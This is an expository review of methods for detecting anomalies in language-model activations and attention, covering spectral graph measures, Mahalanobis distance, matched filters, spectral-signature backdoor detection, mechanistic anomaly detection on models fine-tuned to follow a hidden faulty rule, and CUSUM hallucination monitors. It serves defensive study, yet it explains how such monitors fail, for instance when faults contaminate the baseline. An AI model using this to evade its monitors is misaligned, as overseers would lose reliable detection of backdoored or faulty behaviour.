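In a later, larger study, *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) ran seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 454 mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. People had written the 154 valid proofs, and language models had generated the 300 invalid ones. Noël classified a proof as valid if one measure in one layer fell on the right side of a threshold. For most models the best measure was the high-frequency ratio, which was lower for valid proofs. Effect sizes ranged from 2.09 in Mistral 7B to 3.30 in Phi-3.5-mini.

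| How Noël chose the threshold | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| On the same proofs that it then classified | 85.9–95.6% |
| On separate proofs, with one split of the data | 73.6–83.5% |
| By nested cross-validation, which also chose the measure and layer on separate proofs | 82.8–85.9% |

The highest figures therefore come from thresholds chosen on the test data. Noël attributes the gap to performance lost in calibrating a threshold rather than to overfitting, since the classifier has only one adjustable number. But the search also covered five measures in every layer.

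The labels are a further problem. Noël examined the proofs that Lean rejected but the detector classified as valid, and found that Lean had often rejected them for technical reasons such as a timeout. He then relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid. Each change turned one of the detector's errors into a correct answer, and together they raised its accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points. Noël doesn't report a similar check of the cases where the detector's result matched Lean's. The relabelled set also differs between models, although a proof's validity can't depend on which model processes it. In a manual audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 65 per cent were logically sound or failed only because of missing imports and similar faults. Another 14 per cent were incomplete and included a statement from the model that it had failed.

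Authorship could explain much of the remaining effect. Even after the relabelling, people had written at least three quarters of the valid proofs and none of the invalid ones. The first of Noël's two controls for this compared 16 relabelled proofs with 16 wrong ones, all generated by models. Only the Fiedler value differed significantly (p = 0.002), and the detector had helped select the relabelled proofs.

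In the second, better control, Noël deleted steps from human proofs or substituted wrong lemmas, producing 40 corrupted versions. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the high-frequency ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38, an effect size of 1.10. The invalid proofs in the main comparison averaged 0.45, so the corruption reproduced about 40 per cent of the original difference. However, any edit might change the ratio. Editing proofs to the same extent while keeping them valid, for example by substituting an equivalent lemma, would show how much of the change comes from the broken logic.

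On 227 informal solutions to mathematics problems, the effect size fell to 0.78. The detector's accuracy was 77.1 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for always choosing the more common class. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, its accuracy was 68.4 per cent.

The ratio may still be useful for choosing among candidate proofs. When Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 proofs per problem, picking the one with the lowest ratio gave a correct proof 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.8 per cent for picking the most probable text and 22.4 per cent for picking at random. But text probability was slightly better as a general classifier, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.962 for the ratio.

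### Reported values that the formulas rule out

Some of these numbers can't come from the published formulas. Noël defines smoothness as 1 minus the ratio of the Dirichlet energy to its largest possible value, so it must lie between 0 and 1, but the reported averages run from −0.14 to 1.01. Phi-3.5-mini's effect size of 3.30 is for smoothness in a layer next to one with a negative average.

The Fiedler values are also too high. In a left-to-right model no other token attends to the last one, so after symmetrising, its links to other tokens add up to at most 1/2. For N tokens, this limits the Fiedler value to

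N / (2(N − 1))

The limit is 0.75 for three tokens and 0.51 for 50, so the GPT-2 values of 0.76 to 0.83 in the hallucination study are impossible for any text longer than two tokens. Noël may have used a normalised Laplacian, which divides out the tokens' total weights and has eigenvalues up to 2. That would explain the Fiedler values but not the smoothness.

A third discrepancy is that Noël reports slightly better results when weighting each head by its total attention (94.1 per cent) than when weighting all heads equally (93.6 per cent). As he points out, every head has the same total, so the two methods should give the same result. The difference between the groups of proofs may still be real, but these discrepancies leave open which quantity differs. Someone would have to recompute the measures from the attention weights to find out.

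### A detector that uses eigenvalues without waves

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, keep the direction of attention and analyse each head separately. They define L = D − A, where D holds the average attention that each token receives from itself and the tokens after it. In a left-to-right model, A has only zeros above its diagonal, and so does L. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries:

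eigenvalue of token i = average attention it receives − attention it gives to itself

LapEigvals takes the largest 5 to 100 of these values from every head in every layer, compresses them to 512 numbers, and trains a logistic regression on them to recognise wrong answers. It therefore involves no waves or activations. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels by judging whether each answer was correct.

The table gives test AUROCs for LapEigvals, with the scores for the eigenvalues of A itself in brackets. By the same rule, these eigenvalues are the tokens' attention weights on themselves.

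| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.830 (0.782) | 0.812 (0.724) | 0.821 (0.771) |
| HaluEval | 0.874 (0.819) | 0.828 (0.819) | 0.836 (0.829) |
| NQ Open | 0.827 (0.790) | 0.693 (0.694) | 0.826 (0.798) |
| SQuAD 2 | 0.791 (0.768) | 0.757 (0.749) | 0.795 (0.782) |
| TriviaQA | 0.889 (0.843) | 0.832 (0.804) | 0.872 (0.850) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.829 (0.833) | 0.787 (0.723) | 0.777 (0.802) |

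LapEigvals does better in 15 of the 18 comparisons, so the attention a token receives adds useful information. The scores come from a single training run, and Binkowski and colleagues report the best of five settings for the number of eigenvalues. They compare LapEigvals only with other methods based on attention, so, like HSAD, it still needs to be compared with an ordinary classifier on the activations.

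They suspected that hallucinations involve a bottleneck in the flow of information between tokens. These eigenvalues can't test that idea, because a bottleneck depends on which tokens attend to which, and each eigenvalue describes a single token. An eigenvalue stays the same if the same total attention to its token is divided differently among later tokens.

### Number sequences from constant to chaotic

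Bao and colleagues used the symmetrised graph to study inputs whose complexity they could control. They gave Llama 3.2 3B sequences of three-digit numbers separated by commas, with one token for each number and each comma. The ten families of sequences were a constant, repeating sequences with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers, and three kinds of chaotic sequence. Each family had 20 sequences, and the context ranged from 100 to 2,000 tokens. The researchers averaged each measure over all layers and used the normalised Fiedler value.

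With enough context, the measures separated the families roughly in order of complexity:

- The Fiedler value was lower for chaotic sequences, whose graphs contained tightly linked clusters of tokens.
- The high-frequency ratio fell as the context grew. It fell most for constant and short-period sequences and stayed comparatively high for chaotic ones.
- Spectral entropy grew for every family, and fastest for the complex ones.

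The Fiedler values of the long-period sequences first fell along with those of the chaotic sequences, then began to rise at 300 tokens for period 32 and 400 tokens for period 64. One repeat takes 64 tokens for period 32 and 128 for period 64, so the rise began after about three to five repeats.

A sequence with more distinct numbers might produce more varied activations regardless of their order. To test this, Bao and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each sequence, which keeps the tokens but destroys their order. The differences between families became much smaller, so most of the effect depends on order.

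They also tested whether the graph was necessary by computing the high-frequency ratio and the entropy with an ordinary DCT along the text. The broad trends were the same, but the graph measures separated some families more clearly when both were plotted on the same scale. However, a smaller gap can be just as easy to detect if the sequences within each family also vary less, so a fairer comparison would divide each gap by that variation. The alternating numbers and commas also put the DCT at a disadvantage by adding a high-frequency component to every input. Removing the commas weakened the separation in the graph measures, but the trends remained. Computing the DCT on the number tokens alone would show how much the attention weights add.

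The trends also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and SmolLM3. The families were less distinct in Llama 3.2 1B and in instruction-tuned versions of the models. Ordinary text and program code had lower Fiedler values, higher high-frequency ratios and higher entropy than any of the number sequences.

### What the graph assumes

Symmetrising treats every link as two-way, although information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A high Fiedler value therefore doesn't mean information can travel between any two tokens. Bao and colleagues acknowledge the loss of direction and suggest methods for directed graphs as future work. Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of flow, since a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

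With left-to-right attention, "high frequency" partly means "early in the text". Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. After symmetrising, there is one wave for each token k from the second onwards, which compares that token with the average of those before it. Its eigenvalue is

1/2 + (1/2)(1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/N)

In a 100-token text, this falls from 2.34 for the second token to 0.5 for the last. The rougher half of the waves then captures only differences among about the first 50 tokens, and even the sharpest change near the end counts as smooth. Real attention isn't spread evenly, but Bao and colleagues' plots for a constant and a chaotic sequence both show more high-frequency energy at early tokens. This could also help explain why the ratio falls with context in simple sequences. If only the first few activations are unusual, their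 share of the energy shrinks as the text gets longer.

Averaging the heads can produce a graph that matches none of them. If one head attends to the previous token and another to the first token, the average links each token to both. Noël found that using only the strongest head lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 91.4 per cent, so averaging seems to help his classifier. That doesn't make the average a more accurate description of the heads. Bao and colleagues leave the analysis of separate heads to later work.

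Special tokens can dominate both the links and the signal, since the first token often attracts much of the attention and has extreme activations. In a 100-token graph where every other token is linked only to the first, a signal that is nonzero only at the first token has 99 per cent of its energy in the roughest wave. Bao and colleagues remove the start marker and rescale the remaining attention weights, but Noël doesn't describe doing this.

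The hardest assumption to defend is that frequencies are comparable between inputs, because each text has its own graph. In the three-token example, weakening the link between the second and third tokens from 1 to 0.1 reduces the energy in the roughest wave from 1.5 to about 0.01 and the Dirichlet energy from 9 to 0.9, with the activations unchanged. A difference between two texts' spectra may therefore come from the activations, the attention weights or both.

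Bao and colleagues' DCT comparison partly addresses this, since it uses the same waves for all texts of equal length. They also found similar trends when they counted only the roughest 40, 30 or 20 per cent of the waves. Neither check separates the two sources completely. To separate them, one could take two texts of the same length and compute the spectrum of each text's activations on the other's graph.

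### Does the model use these patterns?

So far the evidence is almost entirely correlational. The abstract of *Geometry of Reason* mentions a causal ablation that links the pattern to induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The body of the paper reports no such experiment, and Noël lists "Diagnostic, not causal" among the limitations.

Bao and colleagues made a first attempt by skipping one layer of Llama 3.2 3B at a time and measuring how much worse it predicted the next number. Skipping the earliest layers did the most damage. Among later layers, skipping layers 14 and 15 hurt predictions most for chaotic sequences, and the high-frequency ratio of those sequences had a local peak at layer 15. In the last layers, however, spectral entropy stayed high while skipping a layer did less damage. They acknowledge that the experiment can't isolate the role of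 the spectrum, because skipping a layer removes everything it computes. They propose removing selected graph frequencies from the activations instead. Since the graph frequencies depend on the attention weights, such a test should fix the graph before changing the activations.

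## Measuring how far an activation departs from a baseline

A researcher can also describe what activations normally look like and flag those that don't fit. The baseline comes from trusted inputs, on which the model behaves as intended. From their activations the researcher computes a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The Mahalanobis distance then scores a new activation x:

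distance(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. A shift of 5 along the first coordinate is half a standard deviation and scores 0.5, while the same shift along the second is five standard deviations and scores 5. Correlation also affects the score. If both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together, so a shift of (1, 1) scores 1.03 while (1, −1) scores 4.47.

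### Whitening and the covariance estimate

Whitening changes the coordinates so that the trusted activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance of x is the ordinary length of the whitened vector z. Whitening is named after white noise, which has a flat power spectrum. For a long stretch of stationary noise, whitening amounts to dividing each frequency component by the square root of its power, so an engineer needs to estimate only one number per frequency. *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions* (2026) does this for a magnetic sensor whose noise appears to be stationary.

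The coordinates of an activation vector have no order, so this shortcut isn't available. A layer with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances. If the trusted activations don't outnumber the coordinates, the activations don't vary in some directions, so Σ has no inverse.

Variance estimates remain unreliable when there are only slightly more activations than coordinates. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used 4,096 coordinates and 5,000 images per class. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that estimates from 5,000 samples would range from about 0.009 to 3.6. In the direction with the smallest estimate, an ordinary new activation would typically appear to be about ten standard deviations from the mean.

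One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls extreme variance estimates back towards plausible values. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use a version that keeps the estimated directions and corrects the variance of each. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety training, also projects the activations onto the directions with the most variance. Projection can miss a fault that lies in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. Such faults were common in the image networks that Hayase and colleagues studied.

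### A known shift: the matched filter

Suppose a fault always adds the same vector δ to the activation, and normal activations are Gaussian. Faulty activations then have mean μ + δ and the same covariance. The best detector for any given rate of false alarms compares the probability of x under the two distributions (a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma). The logarithm of their ratio is half the difference between the squared distances from x to the two means. The terms quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

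log ratio = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − ½ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Engineers call this detector the matched filter. In radar, δ is the known shape of the returning pulse. The score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, with weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, so it has the form of a linear probe. With variances of 100 and 1 and a shift of (5, 5), the weights are 0.05 and 5, so the score depends almost entirely on the lower-variance coordinate.

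A probe trained on labelled examples of normal and faulty activations has to learn these weights from data, and may learn different ones. Holstege and colleagues prove that a common kind of probe is biased towards directions with high variance, and that whitening removes this bias. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one feature reflected the true label, and another, five times larger, agreed with it 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the larger feature and did badly once the agreement fell to 50 per cent. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples.

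A matched filter needs δ or examples from which to estimate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that detectors for particular failures, such as deliberate underperformance on tests, similarly require knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

### The cost of not knowing the shift

The Mahalanobis distance can be used when δ is unknown, but it gives all directions equal weight after whitening, so it includes noise from all of them. For Gaussian activations with d coordinates, the squared distance of a normal activation has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 4,096 coordinates, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90. A fault that shifts the activation by five standard deviations adds only 25 to the squared distance on average.

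A matched filter would detect that shift with an AUROC of 0.9998, however many coordinates there are. The Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of 0.999 with two coordinates but only 0.58 with 4,096. With 4,096 coordinates, an AUROC of 0.9 requires a shift of about 13 standard deviations for the Mahalanobis distance and 1.8 for the matched filter.

With even a poor guess at the direction, the filter can therefore detect the shift better than the distance does. If the guess has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true shift after whitening, the filter's AUROC for the five-standard-deviation shift is 0.64. A guess this close requires some real information about the fault, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016.

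### Estimating the shift from many anomalies

When a collection of activations contains many faulty examples, it can be possible to find their direction without labels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned training data. In one such attack, someone adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. A network trained on these pictures classifies normal images correctly but misclassifies any plane with the mark as a bird.

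If a fraction ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and the poisoned activations differ from the clean ones by Δ on average, the covariance of the whole collection is

Σ(all) = (1 − ε) Σ(clean) + ε Σ(poisoned) + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance along Δ. If this term is large enough, the direction of greatest variance points roughly along Δ, and the poisoned examples lie far out along it. Tran and colleagues call this a spectral signature. "Spectral" here refers to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, not to frequency.

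They trained a network on the poisoned data, took the activations for each label, subtracted the mean, and scored each example by its squared projection onto the direction of greatest variance. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as they expected to be poisoned, and trained a new network. They prove that the method works if Δ is longer than √(6/ε) times the largest standard deviation in any direction. For 5 per cent poisoning, that is about 11 standard deviations.

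The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In the main experiments, the attack succeeded on 74 to 99.9 per cent of marked test images before the removal. Afterwards it succeeded on at most 8.3 per cent, always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels, so training had made the poisoned examples easier to separate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

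Hayase and colleagues found that the method fails when clean activations have more variance in some other direction than the poison adds along Δ. With about 64 to 256 poisoned images, the attack still worked and the defence failed to stop it. They therefore estimate the clean mean and covariance with a method that tolerates some contamination, whiten all the activations, and look for directions whose variance is still above 1. For d coordinates, the estimate needs on the order of d² samples, or about 17 million when d is 4,096, so they first project the activations onto far fewer directions.

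For the final score they adapted a method from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. If S is the covariance of all the whitened activations and s is its largest eigenvalue, the score of a whitened activation z is

score(z) = zᵀ Q z / trace(Q),  with Q = exp( α (S − I) / (s − 1) )

When α is 0, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of coordinates. As α grows, directions with excess variance count for more, and in the limit only the direction of greatest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of one with variance 1. The name comes from the mathematics of the matrix exponential and doesn't involve quantum physics. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal.

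| Marks used in the attack | Poisoned images | Left with α = 0 | Left with α = 4 | Left with the top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage depends on having enough anomalies. Suppose a fault shifts whitened activations by five standard deviations. The variance along the shift is 7.25 if half the examples are faulty, but only 1.025 if one in a thousand is. With 4,096 coordinates and a million normal examples, chance alone would produce a direction with an estimated variance of about 1.13, which would hide the rarer fault.

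### Models that use a faulty rule for some names

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, even when nobody can tell from the output that something is wrong. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained a separate model for each task, such as adding numbers or judging the sentiment of a text.

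The trusted examples were the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group. A detector therefore had to treat harder questions and new Alice-like names as normal while flagging Bob-like names. It never received labelled examples of the faulty rule.

Johnston and colleagues tried many features besides the residual stream. Attribution features estimate how much altering each attention head's output would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Probe-shift features estimate how much such changes would worsen a probe's predictions of the model's answer. They also used SAE strengths and the outputs of a normalizing flow, a network trained to give activations a simple distribution. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares the density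 of trusted activations around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. Quantum entropy, the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture also used the whole set of unlabelled test activations.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio of two Gaussians | 0.828 | |
| Activations, Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | |
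| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| SAE, number of features never active on trusted data | | 0.737 |
| SAE, Mahalanobis without correlations | | 0.729 |
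| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis | | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, probability density | | 0.581 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | 0.642 | |
| Change in answer when the prompt is rephrased | 0.506 | |

These are mean AUROCs over the tasks. The misconception probe is an attempt at a matched filter with a guessed direction. Johnston and colleagues trained it to separate misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that the faulty rules would look like misconceptions. The probe did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require guessing a direction.

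### Where detection failed

Results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives AUROCs for scores combined across layers. An asterisk marks cases where Johnston and colleagues report that the model did not learn to behave differently for the two groups of names.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
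| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622* | 0.517* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571* | 0.532* |
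| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* | 0.365* |

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded models that hadn't learned the faulty rule. But Llama's 0.791 is the average of all ten values in its quantum entropy column, including the three marked with an asterisk, where there was little or nothing to detect. Without those three, Llama's average is 0.90. Mistral's average without modular addition is 0.93, so most of the apparent gap between the models disappears. The Mahalanobis distance still failed on populations and sentiment, where it was close to chance even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

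For the science questions, the correct answer was "true" in over 99 per cent of the trusted examples and "false" in over 99 per cent of the test examples. A correct "false" was therefore unusual compared with the baseline, which could explain why some scores fell below 0.5. The population task had a similar imbalance, yet quantum entropy still separated the groups perfectly on Mistral.

Earlier versions of these tasks used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising a name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. This suggests that the original scores came partly from the names.

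Detection also depended on how far apart the two groups were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the group means by the total variance over all coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance never worked well when the separation was below 0.01, and it rarely worked badly above 0.1, except on the science questions. The Gaussian calculation predicts similar thresholds. If the variance is equal in all 4,096 directions, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.62 at a separation of 0.01 and 0.999 at 0.1. The agreement is only rough because real activations don't have equal variances. But a matched filter would be almost perfect even at 0.01, so activations can still contain the information needed to tell the groups apart when the Mahalanobis distance fails.

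Trying more scores on the same activations added little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of new SAE features. They correlated at only 0.60 with those of the attribution detector, but simply combining activation and attribution features did not improve detection.

### Newer detectors and larger models

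Several recent detectors change what they compare with the baseline. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that averaging the activations over a text before computing the distance, though simple, can make normal and unusual texts indistinguishable. For example, a coordinate that alternates between −1 and 1 has the same mean as one that stays at 0. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects when robots controlled by vision-language models are failing at a task. It fits a separate baseline at each token position, which accounts for statistics that change with position, and uses the largest distance.

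*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares changes in loss instead of measuring distances between activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation signals an anomaly. The paper reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models. Backdoors are a convenient test because the researcher knows when the unusual mechanism is active, but naturally occurring faults may be less distinct.

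The evidence on model size is mixed. Johnston and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that unusual requests were easier to detect in larger models. Their own detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models they tested, but largely because of tasks that Llama hadn't learned, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of capability. There seems to be no published test of these distances on a frontier model with natural faults and ordinary changes in what users ask.

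### From "unusual" to "wrong"

Two of Johnston and colleagues' results suggest that their detectors respond to more than wrong answers. Quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 for modular addition on Mistral, although the model had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. It also worked nearly as well when the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer were the same (0.926) as when they differed (0.964). The high score on matching answers could be an advantage, since the aim is to detect an unusual mechanism even when the answer is right. But the modular addition result suggests that the detector can separate the names even when the model treats them the same way in its answers.

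A third group of names would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers could fine-tune a model to answer correctly for this group too, but leave its names out of the trusted data. A detector of faulty mechanisms should flag only the Bob-like names, while a detector of unfamiliar names would flag both groups.

A harmless change of topic, like a new name, moves activations away from the baseline. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats Mahalanobis scores as signs of how familiar an input is, not how confident the model is in its answer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which screens prompts for safety, labels a prompt as unfamiliar when it is far from both the safe and the unsafe training examples. That label is more accurate than "unsafe".

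AUROC doesn't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in use. Suppose one request in a thousand triggers a fault and 2 per cent of harmless requests concern a new topic. A detector that flags both groups and nothing else catches every fault, but only about one alarm in 21 is real. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the normal examples also had harder questions and new names, so a threshold set on the trusted examples might flag most of the normal ones, even if the Bob-like examples scored higher still.

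One correction subtracts a second distance, measured from a baseline of general text, to lower the scores of text that is rare everywhere. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version, found that it did worse than the uncorrected distance, and did not pursue it.

The opposite error occurs when the fault is already in the baseline. If a model uses the faulty rule on every trusted input, the rule is part of what the detector treats as normal. Partial contamination also does a lot of damage. If a fraction ε of the baseline contains a fault that shifts activations by D standard deviations, the fault moves the mean towards itself and inflates the variance in its own direction. The distance due to the shift falls from D to

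(1 − ε) D / √(1 + ε(1 − ε) D²)

When 5 per cent of the baseline examples are faulty, a shift of 20 standard deviations scores only 4.2, and no shift can score above 4.4. The contamination-tolerant estimates that Hayase and colleagues use reduce this problem when faulty examples are a small minority. They can't help when most of the baseline is faulty, because the detector then measures departures from the faulty behaviour.

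## Detecting a change while text is being processed

A Mahalanobis score evaluates each activation separately. A monitor that runs while a model generates text must also detect changes in the statistics of the activation stream. Such a change may occur at an unknown token, for example because the model has started to generate false claims. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change while raising few false alarms on normal text. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

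### CUSUM

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose values before the change have probability density p₀ and values after it have density p₁. The evidence from token t is the log-likelihood ratio

z(t) = log( p₁(x(t)) / p₀(x(t)) )

which is positive when the value is more typical of the changed stream. If the tokens are independent, the evidence for a change at token k is the sum of z from k to the present. Since k is unknown, CUSUM takes the largest such sum over all k. It doesn't have to store the past, because this maximum, with a floor at zero, follows a simple rule:

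S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t)),  starting from S(0) = 0

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose the increments are −0.5 and −0.5 before the change and 1, 1 and 1 after it. S is then 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, so a threshold of 3 gives an alarm at the third token after the change. A test of single tokens with the same threshold would miss the change, because no increment exceeds 1. Without the reset to zero, 500 normal tokens would bring the total down to −250, and it would take 253 changed tokens to reach the threshold.

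On average, z is negative before the change and positive after it. Its average after the change is D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀ in nats (natural-log units). If the values are Gaussian and the change shifts their mean by δ standard deviations, z is the matched-filter score and D is δ²/2.

### False alarms, delay and Lorden's bound

The mean time to false alarm, γ, is the average number of tokens before an alarm when no change occurs. The detection delay is the average number of tokens between a change and the alarm. Raising the threshold, h, increases both. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for independent tokens, γ is at least e^h, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. A threshold of 4.6 therefore guarantees an average of at least about 100 tokens before a false alarm, and a threshold of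 9.2 guarantees about 10,000.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 how short the delay can be. He considered the worst case over all change points and everything that might have come before them. When γ is large, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

ln γ / D

Each changed token supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs about ln γ nats to keep false alarms that rare, so the average detection delay is at least about ln γ / D tokens. CUSUM reaches this bound as γ grows. For γ = 100, the bound is 9.2 tokens if the mean shifts by one standard deviation and 2.3 tokens if it shifts by two.

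### The onset of hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 answers averaging about 126 tokens each, and 943 of the answers contain a hallucination. The detectors read 33 features per token, and Itkin set the thresholds to give one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. The recurrent detector is a small network that carries a running state from token to token.

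| Detector | Delay for onsets caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with Gaussian densities | about 41 | |
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent, simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent, with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 | |

Each detector's delay is measured only on the onsets it caught, so the delays cover different cases. The nonlinear model caught 40 per cent of onsets and the recurrent CUSUM 24 per cent. If the nonlinear model caught the extra 16 per cent with a delay of 27.5 tokens, it would have been as fast as the recurrent CUSUM on the rest. Itkin also reports a delay that counts all the tokens left in the answer for each miss and each alarm before the onset. This delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

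Itkin's averages imply that about 75 tokens follow a typical onset. With 50 tokens before the onset and 75 after it, an alarm that has a 1 per cent chance of going off at each token would catch 32 per cent of onsets by chance, with an average delay of 32 tokens. The linear detector does about as well as this random alarm. The recurrent detectors don't catch more onsets than the random alarm either, so only their shorter delays are evidence that they detect anything.

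Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens is also lenient. If false alarms occurred at a constant rate, about 72 per cent of faithful answers of average length would contain at least one. Itkin points out that limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of answers would require a rate about a hundred times lower.

Most of the gain in speed came from scoring single tokens better. Replacing the linear model with the nonlinear one cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The hallucinated passages may be too short for accumulating evidence across tokens to help much more. They average about 11 tokens, and under Itkin's model of their lengths, only about 31 per cent are still going 12 tokens after the onset. Itkin also cites a finding by Snel and colleagues that the first hallucinated token is much easier to detect (an AUROC near 0.8) than the following ones (near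 0.5). Such a brief signal would violate CUSUM's assumption that the evidence continues after the change.

The bound of 1.3 tokens is uncertain because it comes from an estimated divergence of 3.5 nats, which assumes that the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated. Itkin calls this the wrong model for the features and attributes the Gaussian CUSUM's 41-token delay to it. An estimate without the Gaussian assumption gives 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens, so that assumption isn't the main problem. But both estimates treat successive tokens as independent, which makes the bound too low. Much of the divergence comes from changes in the features' spread. The shift in their means contributes only 0.40 nats, and a detector that used only this shift would have a bound of 11.5 tokens.

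These results don't show how quickly a hallucination can be detected from activations, because the 33 features are text statistics, entailment scores (estimates of whether one text supports another) and the probabilities the model gave its tokens. Itkin tests detectors on a "hidden state", but that state belongs to the recurrent detector, not the language model.

### CUSUM on output entropy

Xu and colleagues use CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning. After each reasoning step, they have the model give a provisional answer and average the entropy of its next-token probabilities over that answer. This average is high before the model settles on an answer and tends to drop suddenly when it does. They estimate p₀ and p₁ using histograms from 100 reasoning traces and stop the reasoning when CUSUM raises an alarm.

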